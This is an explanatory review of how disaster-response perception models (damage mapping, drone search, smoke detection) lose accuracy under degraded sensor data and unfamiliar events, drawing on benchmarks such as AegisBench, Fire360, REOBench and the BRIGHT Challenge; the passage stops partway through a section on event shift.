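# Perception models in disaster response: robustness to degraded sensor data

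## What do perception models do in a disaster, and what degrades their inputs?

A perception model is a machine-learning model that turns sensor data into a finding, such as "this building is damaged" or "there is a person here". The sensor may be a camera, a radar, a thermal imager, a microphone or an X-ray machine. These models are appealing partly because they can process large volumes of data. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery per day, more than the experts on the scene can look through. But the flood or fire that makes people want an answer quickly also tends to spoil the data the answer depends on.

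### What the models are for

Damage mapping works from overhead images. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the BRIGHT Challenge, a competition that gave entrants an ordinary satellite photograph from before a disaster and a radar image from after it. The model had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. Response teams can use such a map to decide where to search and where to send supplies. The radar image comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which an aircraft or satellite sends out microwaves and combines the echoes it collects along its path into one image. SAR works at night because it supplies its own illumination, and in bad weather because microwaves pass through cloud and smoke. But a SAR image looks very little like a photograph, so the model must compare two very different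 images of the same place.

Drones fly lower than satellites and record finer detail. Their ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers, is 2 to 5 centimetres, compared with 30 to 50 for the satellites that earlier damage-mapping systems used. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Florida's emergency managers used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. A drone photographs the area, and mapping software stitches the photographs into an orthomosaic, a map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. An operator lays existing building outlines over the map, the model grades the pixels inside each outline, and a sum over those pixels gives each building one damage label. The managers use the resulting maps and damage counts to direct aid.

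Flood mapping has a simpler output, a label for each pixel. Chen and colleagues list the 2021 ETCI flood detection contest, in which entrants marked flooded ground in radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites. A flood map informs the sort of decision that Pak and Mostafavi (2025) assign to incident commanders in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, such as when to order an evacuation or how to route supplies around a blocked highway.

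The public already sees some of the results for wildfires. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026), which is Google's own account, says the company maps the boundaries of active fires from satellite imagery in 34 countries and shows them in its search and map products, where drivers can act on them. Google is also working on FireSat, a satellite constellation meant to detect fires of about 5 by 5 metres. Thermal cameras and drones also monitor forests for new fires, according to the review *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026). These systems raise an alarm with a position, and responders then decide whether to send a crew while the fire is small.

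In searches for missing people, perception models often have to detect objects that cover only a few pixels. In July 2025, rescuers on Monviso, a mountain in the Italian Alps, ran software over drone photographs to look for a hiker who had been missing for nearly a year. According to NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, the software flagged a few pixels of an odd colour. After a delay for rain and fog, the team flew the drone back and confirmed that the pixels were a helmet. The coordination centre then sent a helicopter, which recovered the body. Other teams search with thermal cameras, as German rescuers did in an exercise in Bavaria described by the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025).

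Casualty triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are more wounded than medics. Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, watched a University of Maryland team, RoboScout, rehearse it on a simulated pile-up of 13 vehicles. In the ten minutes before the medics went in, two drones and three robot dogs located and photographed the victims, and an algorithm assessed their injuries. The medics got a map on a tablet, with what Gupta and Passerone

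Team RoboScout's robots carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones, and the team's pins are colour-coded by urgency of care, Herschbach reports in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (2026). Each pin relies on what *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of image models, calls object detection. One camera picks up tiny changes in the colour of facial skin, which software converts into a heart rate, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*.

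In a pandemic, the sensors collect data on patients. Liu and colleagues mention thermal sensors for contactless COVID-19 screening, where a high reading leads to a closer check. A model can also estimate the probability of infection from a chest X-ray, which a doctor may consider when deciding whom to isolate.

### How the input degrades

Some image degradation happens before light reaches the lens. Cloud completely hides the ground from optical satellites. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) is a useful catalogue of other causes. The preprint comes from a high school and its degradations are synthetic, but the optics are standard and the code is public. Smoke and dust scatter light, and differ mainly in colour and patchiness. Muddy water makes every colour browner and reduces contrast. Sun glint on a flooded field drives pixels to their maximum value. Darkness reduces the number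 of photons, so random noise makes up a larger share of what the sensor records.

Capturing and compressing images also degrades them. Wind shakes the drone and blurs the picture. The strongest blur in *AegisBench* spreads each point over 100 pixels, while most people in the photographs are roughly 32 to 96 pixels across. Coarse resolution also removes detail. Imagery from the 2024 hurricanes ranged from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres per pixel, so a house ten metres wide spans about 600 pixels at the finest resolution and 40 at the coarsest. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which makes up most of the image of a small or distant target.

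Disasters can also cut off or delay sensor data. A power cut shuts down cameras and radio masts, a flood can wash away the river gauge measuring it, and a drone crew may have only a slow satellite link for sending gigabytes of photographs. Even a flawless image may be of little use to a rescue team if it arrives a day late.

The data that accompanies an image can be wrong or missing even when the image itself is perfect. The drone system in Florida needs building outlines from an existing dataset, and if an outline is a few metres off, the model grades lawn as though it were roof. The BRIGHT method needs a photograph from before the disaster, and without a recent one the model has no sound basis for comparison.

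These faults occur together because they share a cause. A hurricane brings cloud and wind, cuts the power and the phone network, and moves or flattens the houses on the map. In Dekle Beach, Florida, Manzini and colleagues report, a weak connection led the field team to reduce its imagery to 25.3 centimetres per pixel before sending it. The building outlines were also out of place, and the researchers discarded the model's results. Tests seldom combine faults in this way. Vinaykumar and Kamasani apply one degradation at a time, and acknowledge that a real night flood combines several. The DARPA Triage Challenge, the Pentagon-funded contest that RoboScout won, went further in 2025, when its conditions included smoke, darkness and visual obstructions (Smith, 2025, *DARPA Triage Challenge Names DART, MSAI as Top Performers in Second-Year Event*).

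### The arithmetic of haze

Smoke is the easiest of these to put into numbers. The standard model of haze, which goes back to Harald Koschmieder in 1924, is

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−τ).

Here, I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would record through clear air. The transmission t is the fraction of the scene's light that reaches the camera, between 0 and 1. The airlight A is the brightness of haze thick enough to hide everything behind it. The optical depth τ measures how much scattering and absorbing material lies along the line of sight.

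When a jacket and the rock beside it are behind the same smoke, the airlight term is equal for both. Subtracting their brightnesses cancels this term and leaves the clear-air difference multiplied by t. The heaviest smoke in *AegisBench* has an optical depth of 1.39, so t is about 0.25 and roughly a quarter of the light from the scene reaches the sensor. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.20 between jacket and rock shrinks to 0.05. If the sensor has fixed noise of 0.02, that noise goes from a tenth of the difference in clear air to two fifths in the smoke.

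Because t falls exponentially with depth, doubling the depth of that smoke lowers t to about 0.06. The difference between jacket and rock is then 0.012, which is smaller than the noise.

Contrast explains only part of the drop in detector performance. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that dust reduced their detectors' performance more than smoke did at nearly the same contrast, but they did not isolate the reason.

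### Hidden information and lost information

If t and A are known, software can remove the haze by solving the equation for J, which restores the difference of 0.20. But the calculation divides by t, so it also multiplies the noise by four. The picture looks clearer to a person, although the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. Removing the haze can still help a model trained only on clear pictures, because the jacket was already in the hazy data and the model failed to pick it out.

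Processing cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded. It cannot reveal a house under thick cloud in an optical photograph, or restore the texture of a roof where glare has pushed the pixels to their maximum value. Any detail a model fills in there is a guess based on other roofs.

It can be hard to tell whether information in a degraded image is hidden or lost. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compared detectors on photographs they had darkened to about a third of the original light. In a set of wilderness images, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people while RT-DETR found none, so the pixels still held enough information to detect many of them. At a much darker setting every detector failed, and extra training on darkened images recovered only part of the loss. They conclude that some of the remaining loss may be due to a limit of the sensor, but say their evidence does not settle it.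 The distinction matters for budgets because better training can help when information is hidden, but recovering lost information requires another sensor or another flight.

### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. Suppose ten people are lost in a valley and the model marks eight spots, six of which are people. Its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 0.75. The model gives each candidate a confidence score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which a candidate counts. With a lower threshold, the model might mark thirty spots, nine of which are people. Recall rises to 0.9, but precision falls to 0.3 and somebody has to check twenty-one false alarms. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how many people and drones are free to check.

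Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on a single threshold. To compute it, one lowers the threshold step by step, records precision at each level of recall, and averages the results into a score from 0 to 1. With several classes, such as the three damage labels in BRIGHT, mAP is the mean of the class scores. It is useful for comparing models, but a rescue team flies with one threshold, and mAP does not measure performance at that threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore report recall at a threshold they fixed in advance on clean images. They also report mAP to check that their results were not due to the choice of threshold.

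Published mAP figures also depend on how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The usual measure is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. On the same clean wilderness photographs, the same Faster R-CNN detector scored 0.785 when a ratio of 0.5 was enough and 0.518 when the score was averaged over stricter thresholds up to 0.95. Chen and colleagues use the stricter average, on building outlines, so their figures should not be compared with scores that require only 0.5.

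### Bad pictures and unfamiliar disasters

Even a sharp, well-lit image can differ from the ones a model learned from. Event shift is the difference between the disasters a model was trained on and the one it is used in: the place, the hazard, the sensor, and the pattern and share of damage. Chen and colleagues designed their final test around event shift, using two events from 2025 that were absent from the training data. In the test set, the California wildfire destroyed 65% of the buildings, while the hurricane in Jamaica left 55% damaged but still standing. The California image tiles held about 70 buildings each and the Jamaican ones about 19. A model that has learned patterns from one event, such as how often a building near a ruin is also a ruin, will apply them to the other. Medicine has a similar problem because, as Gupta and Passerone point out, scans differ with the patients, the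 imaging protocol and the equipment.

They treat such shifts separately from noisy and distorted inputs, a distinction worth keeping in disaster work. Testing a model on familiar images degraded in graded steps measures its robustness to poor image quality, while testing it on disasters held out of training measures its robustness to new events. A model can do well on either test and badly on the other, so a good score on one is weak evidence of how it will do on the other.

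Field data usually combines degraded inputs with unfamiliar settings. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested one of their detectors on real night photographs from drones, it detected almost none of the people. The photographs showed lit city streets, while the detector was trained on staged rescue scenes in open terrain, so the darkness, the unfamiliar setting, or both may have caused the failure. Vinaykumar and Kamasani say that testing on daytime photographs of the same streets would help separate these causes, but they have not yet done so.

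## How far does accuracy fall when the image is degraded?

A corruption benchmark compares a model's score on clean images with its score on degraded copies. The people, the terrain and the model stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the degradation. AegisBench, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani built for drones that search for missing people, works this way.

### People in drone photographs

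AegisBench simulates nine conditions across four types of disaster: sun glint, muddy water and standing water for floods; smoke and orange firelight for wildfires; rain, motion blur and low light for storms; and dust for earthquakes. It applies each condition at three severities, so each test set has 28 versions, including the clean images. Testing three detectors on two datasets gives 168 results.

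The first dataset, HERIDAL, has 101 test photographs of wilderness taken from high altitude, showing 337 people. The second, SARD, has 862 test frames from lower-flying drones. Actors play injured and lost people, who appear 1,097 times. Of the three detectors, Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. YOLOv11 locates and classifies objects in one pass. RT-DETR is a transformer, a network that relates every part of an image to every other part. All three were trained only on clean images.

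Vinaykumar and Kamasani fixed each detector's threshold at the value that gave the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a separate set of clean images. Retuning the threshold for each condition would have measured best-case performance that no rescue team gets. The table gives recall at the fixed threshold under the most severe degradation.

| Condition | HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | HERIDAL, RT-DETR | HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | SARD, Faster R-CNN | SARD, RT-DETR | SARD, YOLOv11 |
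|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| Smoke | 0.148 | 0.320 | 0.407 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.391 |
| Dust | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.104 | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Muddy water | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.163 | 0.180 | 0.074 | 0.191 |
| Rain | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.855 |
| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On SARD, YOLOv11 finds 81% of the people in the lightest smoke, 67% in the middle setting and 39% in the heaviest. In dust of nearly the same optical depth, it finds 67%, 27% and 6%.

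No detector is best under every kind of degradation. In the heaviest smoke on HERIDAL, YOLOv11 finds 41% of the people and Faster R-CNN finds 15%. In the strongest firelight, Faster R-CNN finds 40% and YOLOv11 finds 15%. Wildfires produce both smoke and firelight, so an agency that chose a detector on the smoke result would have the weaker one for firelight. HERIDAL is small, so these figures have some sampling error. The 95% interval for YOLOv11 in the heaviest smoke is 33% to 49%.

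The conditions in the table are not directly comparable because each has its own measure of severity, such as contrast for muddy water and average brightness for low light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the steps to run from mild to severe and did not fit them to measurements from real incidents. Averages over the steps can also mislead. Averaged across flooding's three conditions and all severities, the detectors lose 23% to 30% of their recall, less than for any other type of disaster, but at the muddiest water step Faster R-CNN finds only 2% of the people in HERIDAL.

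### Nobody found in low light

The strongest low-light setting keeps 4.5% of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to a dim dusk. A recall of exactly zero for three detectors on two datasets looks suspicious, and they checked several ways it could be an artefact.

Lowering the detection threshold would recover almost none of the recall lost in the dark. Mean average precision (mAP), which covers all thresholds, would have stayed high if the detectors still recognised people but with less confidence, yet it fell to 0.010 or less for every detector. In muddy water, part of the loss does come from the threshold. On HERIDAL, YOLOv11's recall there is 0.163 at its fixed threshold, but its mAP is 0.392. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall that a detector reaches at any threshold, so some lower threshold would have found at least about 39% of the people. An operator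 could recover this part of the loss by accepting more false alarms.

YOLOv11 also did badly in low light when Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained it on SARD twice more from different random seeds. The three runs found 18%, 20% and 23% of the people in the mildest low light, and none in the strongest. They did not repeat this for the other detectors or for HERIDAL, so an unlucky training run could be to blame for those results.

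The reported error bars can't show the uncertainty in a detection rate of zero. They come from randomly resampling the test images, and if every person was missed, every resample also gives zero. A common rule of thumb for no successes in n trials puts the upper limit near 3/n, which is 0.3% for the 1,097 people in SARD. The real margin is somewhat wider because neighbouring video frames resemble one another.

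Vinaykumar and Kamasani also checked the simulation against real photographs. They took the 300 darkest images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. YOLOv11 trained on SARD found 2 of the 759 people in them. That is close to the simulated result, although the move from open terrain to city streets may explain some of the misses.

The simulation makes the image dimmer, noisier and slightly bluer together, and nobody has yet varied these separately, so it remains unclear which change lowers accuracy. A real camera responds to dusk with a longer exposure or more amplification, which makes its pictures brighter than the simulated ones but adds blur or noise. If dimness is the main cause of the lower accuracy, the simulation overstates the problem for such a camera, but if noise is the main cause, brightening the picture will not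 help.

### Glare, blur and rain

Unlike darkness, glare causes many false alarms. On SARD, the strongest glare lowers Faster R-CNN's recall from 88% to 63%, a moderate loss compared with others in the table. But false alarms rise from 33 to 655 and precision falls from 0.97 to 0.51, so nearly half of the detections are wrong. Glare scatters bright patches over the image, and some of them probably look enough like a person to pass the detection threshold. Darkness lowers the contrast of the people in the image until nothing passes, without adding such shapes. This explanation is an inference, because Vinaykumar and Kamasani counted the errors but did not trace individual ones.

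Most of the accuracy lost in AegisBench comes from missed detections. An operator can see a false alarm, though checking it takes time, but an empty frame looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has missed someone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compared each surviving box with the box the same detector had drawn on the clean image. For YOLOv11 on SARD, the average overlap never fell below 0.78, even where recall had dropped almost to zero. The detector either finds a person in about the right place or misses them. Blur on HERIDAL is an exception, where even the mildest setting moves the few boxes that survive.

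Rain and blur reduce recall far more on HERIDAL than on SARD. The strongest rain leaves recall at 78% to 86% on SARD and at 6% or less on HERIDAL. The strongest blur leaves it at 33% to 48% on SARD and near zero on HERIDAL. The design of the test is a simpler explanation for this gap than high-flying drones coping badly with rain. The length of a blur or a rain streak scales with the width of the image. At the strongest setting, the blur is 100 pixels long in a HERIDAL photograph, which is 4,000 pixels wide, and 16 pixels long in a SARD frame, which is 640 pixels wide. People are of similar size in pixels in both datasets, so a HERIDAL figure smears across more than its own width, while most SARD figures smear across half of theirs or less. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not tested blur set in proportion to the size of the people, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

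### What extra training gained and cost

If detectors fail in the dark because they have never seen dark images, training on such images should help. Vinaykumar and Kamasani gave each SARD detector a second round of training on every clean image and a darkened copy of it. The copies used only the two milder low-light settings, so the detectors could still be tested on the strongest setting without having trained on it. The researchers then chose new thresholds on clean images and repeated the tests under all 28 conditions.

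| Detector | Recall in strongest low light, before | After | Mean change in recall, 24 other degraded conditions | Conditions that lost more than 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.121 | +0.037 | 0 of 24 |
| RT-DETR | 0.000 | 0.059 | −0.043 | 17 of 24 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.000 | 0.188 | −0.019 | 8 of 24 |

All three models improved at a level of darkness absent from their training images, so a gap in the training data explains part of the original failure. The best of them still misses four people in five, which is far too many for search work. RT-DETR improved least and lost the most accuracy elsewhere, falling by 0.116 in its worst other condition and by 0.030 on clean images. Faster R-CNN seems to have lost no accuracy, but its new threshold was 0.65 instead of 0.96. The lower threshold accepts weaker detections, which may account for some of its improvement in other conditions.

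On the real night photographs, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people, compared with 2 before retraining. A procurement officer who saw only the simulated result would greatly overestimate how much the extra training helped with night searches.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani turn these findings into five things that a report on such a detector should contain:

1. Recall in each named condition (night, smoke, dust, flood water, rain), at the one threshold the team will fly with.
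2. A measure that does not depend on the threshold, to tell a badly set detector from a blind one.
3. For blur and rain, the size of the image and of the people in pixels, because the result does not carry over to other sizes.
4. Precision in each condition as well as recall, since glare does much of its harm through false alarms.
5. For any fix, its effect on every condition and on real images, including the conditions it was not meant for.

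An agency could follow the list to test a detector it is thinking of buying, because the code runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

### Real smoke, without a clear view to compare

*Fire360* (Tiwari, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) uses real degradation instead. Its 228 videos, about 50 hours in all, were filmed with a 360-degree camera during drills at a firefighter training institute. The footage covers day and night and includes smoke-filled rooms, with the smoke graded from 1 to 5. Most of the systems tested are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. None of the systems had been trained on the footage.

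| Task | Best model score | Human experts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a frame | 53.8% (GPT-4o) | 91.4% | Correct answers |
| Describe the action in a clip | 0.341 (GLaMM) | 0.85 | Overlap with reference wording (BLEU-4) |
| Locate a piece of equipment | 38.4% (Grounding DINO) | 85.2% | Mean overlap with the true box |
| Spot a breach of safety rules | 32.5% (Qwen-VL) | 94.6% | Agreement with a checklist |
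| Match an intact object to a burnt one | 39.8% (GPT-4o) | 83.5% | Correct matches |

The questions are ones an incident commander might ask, such as whether the exit door is visible through the smoke. GPT-4o answered fewer than 10% correctly in the most degraded scenes, while the experts stayed above 80% in every combination of smoke and light. Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, reached an average overlap of 68% in clear scenes and 23% in poor visibility. If experts could answer four in five questions from the same frames, the frames still contained the information needed, and the models failed to extract it.

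It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from smoke, because the smoky scenes also differ from the clear ones in other ways. They are often indoors and filmed from a helmet or by hand. Some of the errors arise because flattening a 360-degree view stretches the picture. When Tiwari and colleagues converted the frames to an ordinary flat view, GPT-4o's score rose from 53.8% to 62.4% and Grounding DINO's from 38.4% to 47.1%.

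The samples are also small, with only 100 questions. The gap between experts and GPT-4o is 38 points overall but averages 57 points across the combinations of smoke and light, which suggests that the hardest combinations contain few of the questions. For the matching task, Tiwari and colleagues give GPT-4o an interval of 37.6% to 42.2%, which is too narrow for 154 objects. A simple binomial calculation gives roughly 32% to 48%. The experts are still clearly ahead with the wider interval, but the ranking among the models may not hold. The scores date from May 2025, and GPT-4o belongs to an earlier generation of models.

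### Satellite and aerial images

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests foundation models on images taken from above. These models learn general features from very large image collections before being adapted to a task. The study applies twelve corruptions at five severities. Some imitate weather (cloud, haze, changes of brightness), some imitate sensor or transmission faults (blur, noise, missing strips, compression), and some rotate, rescale or shift the image. The six tasks range from naming the type of scene to answering questions about it.

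Their summary measure is the score on clean images minus the average score over all the corruptions:

Δ = accuracy(clean) − average over corruptions c of accuracy(c).

That average can hide large differences in accuracy. RVSA, one of the models, correctly identifies the type of scene in 84.6% of clean images and 55.3% of corrupted ones, a drop of 29 points. Its accuracy is 23.5% with motion blur but 77.2% when the image is shifted.

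The loss of accuracy depends as much on the task as on the corruption. When RVSA labels each pixel of a city image by land cover, the same motion blur lowers its score only from 69.8 to 65.3, while missing strips and random black and white pixels lower it to about 45. In object detection, blur lowers RVSA's mAP by 8 points on a scale of 100, and rescaling the image lowers it by 15. The set-up may explain part of the difference between tasks, since Li and colleagues attached a single simple layer to the models for naming scenes and much larger components for the other two tasks.

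The way a model was trained also makes a difference. Models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, such as RVSA, lost 12 to 29 points in naming scenes, while models trained to match images to captions lost 5 to 8. Li and colleagues think captions lead a model to rely more on the content of a scene and less on the texture of its pixels. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it. The advantage of training with captions mostly disappears in object detection, where both groups lost 5 to 9 points.

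REOBench has two large gaps for disaster work. It contains no radar images, and no task in which a model compares photographs from before and after an event, as many damage-mapping systems do. Its simulated cloud must also have left most of the ground visible, because RVSA's scores fell by only 4 to 7 points under it.

Simulated cloud can make a test invalid. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a stress test of similar models, leaves it out of pixel-labelling tasks because in one of the datasets the models have to label real cloud. Adding simulated cloud would change the correct labels as well as the image.

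### Detectors that look for smoke

In wildfire detection, smoke is the target rather than an obstacle, as it has been so far, and a faint plume near the horizon has little contrast to begin with. *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models* (Ide and Yang, 2024) tested two detectors for fixed surveillance cameras: YOLOv8n, a small relative of the YOLO detector in AegisBench, and a version of RT-DETR. Both were trained on 2,704 images and tested on 1,661 camera frames that all contained smoke.

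The first test mixes random noise into the whole image:

x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr.

At a noise level of 0.21, the image keeps 79% of its contrast, and the added random noise has a standard deviation 21% as large as that of the image's own brightness values. Ide and Yang describe the change as barely visible, little more than a dimming of the picture, but YOLOv8n lost 51% of its mAP and RT-DETR lost 87%. At a noise level of 0.4, YOLOv8n lost 90% and RT-DETR lost 99%.

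In the examples Ide and Yang show, YOLOv8n missed all but thick white smoke, which appears later in a fire, while RT-DETR began to mark empty sky as smoke. In AegisBench, RT-DETR also lost a larger share of its recall on SARD than YOLOv11 did for every type of disaster, but the difference was at most about 4 percentage points. Ide and Yang note that other studies found transformers more resistant to noise when training data was plentiful, and they suspect that smoke images are too scarce.

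The second test pastes a white cloud, 25 pixels square, at each of 625 positions in every frame. YOLOv8n mistook the cloud for smoke at one position in 32 of the 1,661 frames, and RT-DETR did so at one to three positions in 91 frames. Most of these mistakes occurred where the cloud was close to real smoke. It is best to leave aside the paper's claim that one pasted cloud overturned about half of YOLOv8n's smoke detections, because its equations define that number as the reverse, a missed plume turning into a detection.

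Cloud is a much bigger problem for smoke detection from satellite images. Chodavarapu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery via CBAM-Augmented EfficientNet*, trained a classifier to sort small image patches into light, moderate and heavy smoke. It classified 91.1% of clean patches correctly. Strong blur lowered accuracy only to 87.9%, but even mild simulated cloud lowered it to 43.7% and mild noise to 47.3%. Heavy smoke made up 52% of the test patches, so labelling every patch "heavy" would have been more accurate than the classifier was with cloud or noise. Chodavarapu explains that the classifier mistook cloud for heavy smoke, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a classifier that always did so would have scored 52%.

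A more serious problem is that Chodavarapu calculated the labels from the colours of the same images that the classifier sees. Chodavarapu acknowledges that the accuracy measures agreement with a colour formula and may not reflect how much smoke was in the air. The use of colour also helps to explain why blur did so little harm, since blurring a patch hardly changes its overall colour. Blur would be more of a problem in detecting a person who covers 50 pixels in a drone photograph, because that depends on more than overall colour.

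### Single conditions and real storms

The simulated tests show that low light alone lowered a detector's score from 89% to zero on the same photographs. Footage of a real night search could not show this, because nobody has a daylight picture of the same people in the same positions. Fire360 has the same weakness.

However, results for single conditions do not predict accuracy when conditions combine, as in a storm. In the example of the jacket and the rock, with sensor noise of 0.02, the heaviest smoke reduces the difference between them to 0.05, and dusk at a quarter of the daylight would do the same. That difference is still above the noise, but smoke at dusk reduces it to 0.0125, which is below. A detector might therefore pass separate tests for smoke and dusk but fail completely when the two coincide.

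Some newer benchmarks combine types of degradation. *ReLATE* (2026), which covers matching drone photographs to satellite images, includes 27 corruptions, 8 of which are compound. The models train on clean images and receive no information about the type or severity of the corruption.

Severity is the other weak point. AegisBench gives its smoke and low light in physical units, so a team could compare them with a measurement on site, but that does not show how often a real fire reaches the heaviest setting. *RSPDBench* (2026), a benchmark for satellite models, bases its severity levels on real instruments. Its mildest noise is comparable to what the specification for Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites allows, and its stronger levels represent poorer sensors or darker targets. However, a sensor specification does not cover the weather during a disaster.

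Some of the evidence is also thin. The zero recall in low light, the contrast between the two datasets in rain and blur, and the drawbacks of extra training all come from one preprint, AegisBench, which trained each detector only once for most of its results. The finding that the smoke classifier collapses under cloud comes from a single-author preprint. The scores for REOBench, Fire360 and the camera tests come from the teams that designed those tests.

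## Does a model that worked on past disasters work on the next one?

In the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, models had to map a fire and a hurricane that were absent from the training data. Most did badly, even though the images were clear. Corruption benchmarks don't test for this, because they degrade the image and keep the disaster the same.

### Familiar and unseen disasters in the BRIGHT Challenge

Entrants trained their models on pairs of photographs and radar images from 14 disasters of seven kinds, from earthquakes to armed conflict. The images contained about 245,000 labelled buildings. In the development phase, Chen and colleagues scored the models on other image tiles from the same 14 disasters, keeping the labels secret. In the final phase, they used images of the California wildfire and the Jamaican hurricane.

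The team that won the development phase, on familiar disasters, reached an mAP of 0.513 but fell to 0.069 on the unseen ones. The best score on the unseen disasters was 0.182, from a different team. Every team with a ranked score in both phases did worse in the second, and a simple public baseline fell from 0.184 to 0.021.

The order of the teams changed too. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An agency that had bought the development-phase winner would have had a system that scored less than half as high as the best one on the new disasters.

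Part of the fall probably comes from the contest rules. In the development phase, a team could submit up to 20 times a day against the same hidden labels, whereas the final phase allowed ten submissions in total. Each score reveals a little about the labels, so a team that keeps every change that raises its score will keep some that helped only by luck. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a slow leak of information, which happens even if nobody sees the test data.

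Two unseen events are also too few to estimate the size of the gap reliably. They differed from the training disasters in sensor, season and geography as well as in damage, so the effect of a new disaster can't be separated from the effect of new imaging conditions. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the organisers had already aligned each photograph with its radar image. A response team has to align the images itself, and an error of a few metres can be as wide as a house.

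### What the winning teams did differently

The two winning teams, which scored 0.182 and 0.181, independently made the same two choices. They processed the photograph and the radar image in separate networks before combining them, and they treated finding the buildings and grading the damage as separate tasks. The photograph shows every building intact, so it gives reliable outlines, and the radar image then provides evidence of what happened inside each outline.

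An alternative to using separate networks is to add the radar image to the photograph as a fourth colour channel. The second-place team scored 0.120 in validation with this method and 0.264 with separate networks. On the unseen disasters, the first-place team scored 0.054 with the added channel and 0.110 with separate networks.

That team also tested a model that used only the photograph, which was taken before the disaster. This model had no information about the damage, yet it scored 0.041, about twice as much as the public baseline, which used both images. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that very little of what the baseline had learned about damage in radar images carried over to the new events.

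The first-place team then adapted its model to each new disaster. A separate classifier identified the type of disaster, and the team adjusted the decision thresholds for that type. For wildfires, where most affected buildings burn down completely, it lowered the threshold for labelling a building destroyed and raised the one for labelling it only damaged. Next, the team ran the model on the unlabelled test images, discarded predictions that did not fit the type of disaster, and retrained the model using the remaining confident predictions as labels, known as pseudo-labels. Finally, it combined the outputs of three models.

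Together these steps raised the score from 0.110 to 0.182, although the team did not measure the effect of each one separately. The team's entry was the only ranked one to exceed 0.1 on the wildfire. A model that retrains on its own pseudo-labels can become more confident in its mistakes, and Chen and colleagues do not measure how often that happened. The filter is also based on the assumption that fires destroy most houses, so it will discard correct predictions if a fire scorches most houses and destroys few.

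### Holding out a whole event

Most validation splits tiles at random, so tiles from the same disaster end up in both the training and test sets. Neighbouring tiles tend to have the same building style, satellite, viewing angle and season, and a similar proportion of damage. A model can score well by learning these features, which won't help it in the next disaster. Event-holdout validation removes this advantage by training the model on all disasters but one and testing it on the one left out, ideally repeating this for several disasters.

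The second-place team tested its model on held-out events before the final. The model scored 0.267 on an ordinary validation split and 0.148 on the held-out events, then 0.181 in the final. The event holdout underestimated the final score by 0.033, while the ordinary split overestimated it by 0.086. One team's result doesn't establish how accurate event holdouts are in general, but this one would have prepared the team for a drop that surprised many others.

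Much of the published evidence comes from the easier kind of test, in which a model is tested on the same disasters it was trained on. Dietrich, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) point out in *GeBDA* that this is true of the usual training and test sets in both BRIGHT and xBD. (xBD is the most widely used collection of damage images, with 19 disasters and about 850,000 labelled buildings.) Their model, which answers in text, graded buildings in xBD with an F1 score of 77%. For the 2023 Maui fires, which the model had not seen in training, they only compared its output with the official damage map by eye. On xBD, the model sometimes gave a whole image tile a single damage class when the buildings in it differed, an error that would matter most at the edge of a burnt area.

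Testing a model on a disaster held out of its training data doesn't guarantee that it will work on the next one. Cioppa and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict performance on new data from a benchmark, even a careful one. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results on several held-out disasters and pay particular attention to the worst result.

### Damage that looks different and damage that is more common

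Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, divide event shift into two parts. If π is the share of buildings that are damaged, the images from one disaster are a mixture:

P(x) = πP_d(x) + (1 − π)P_n(x).

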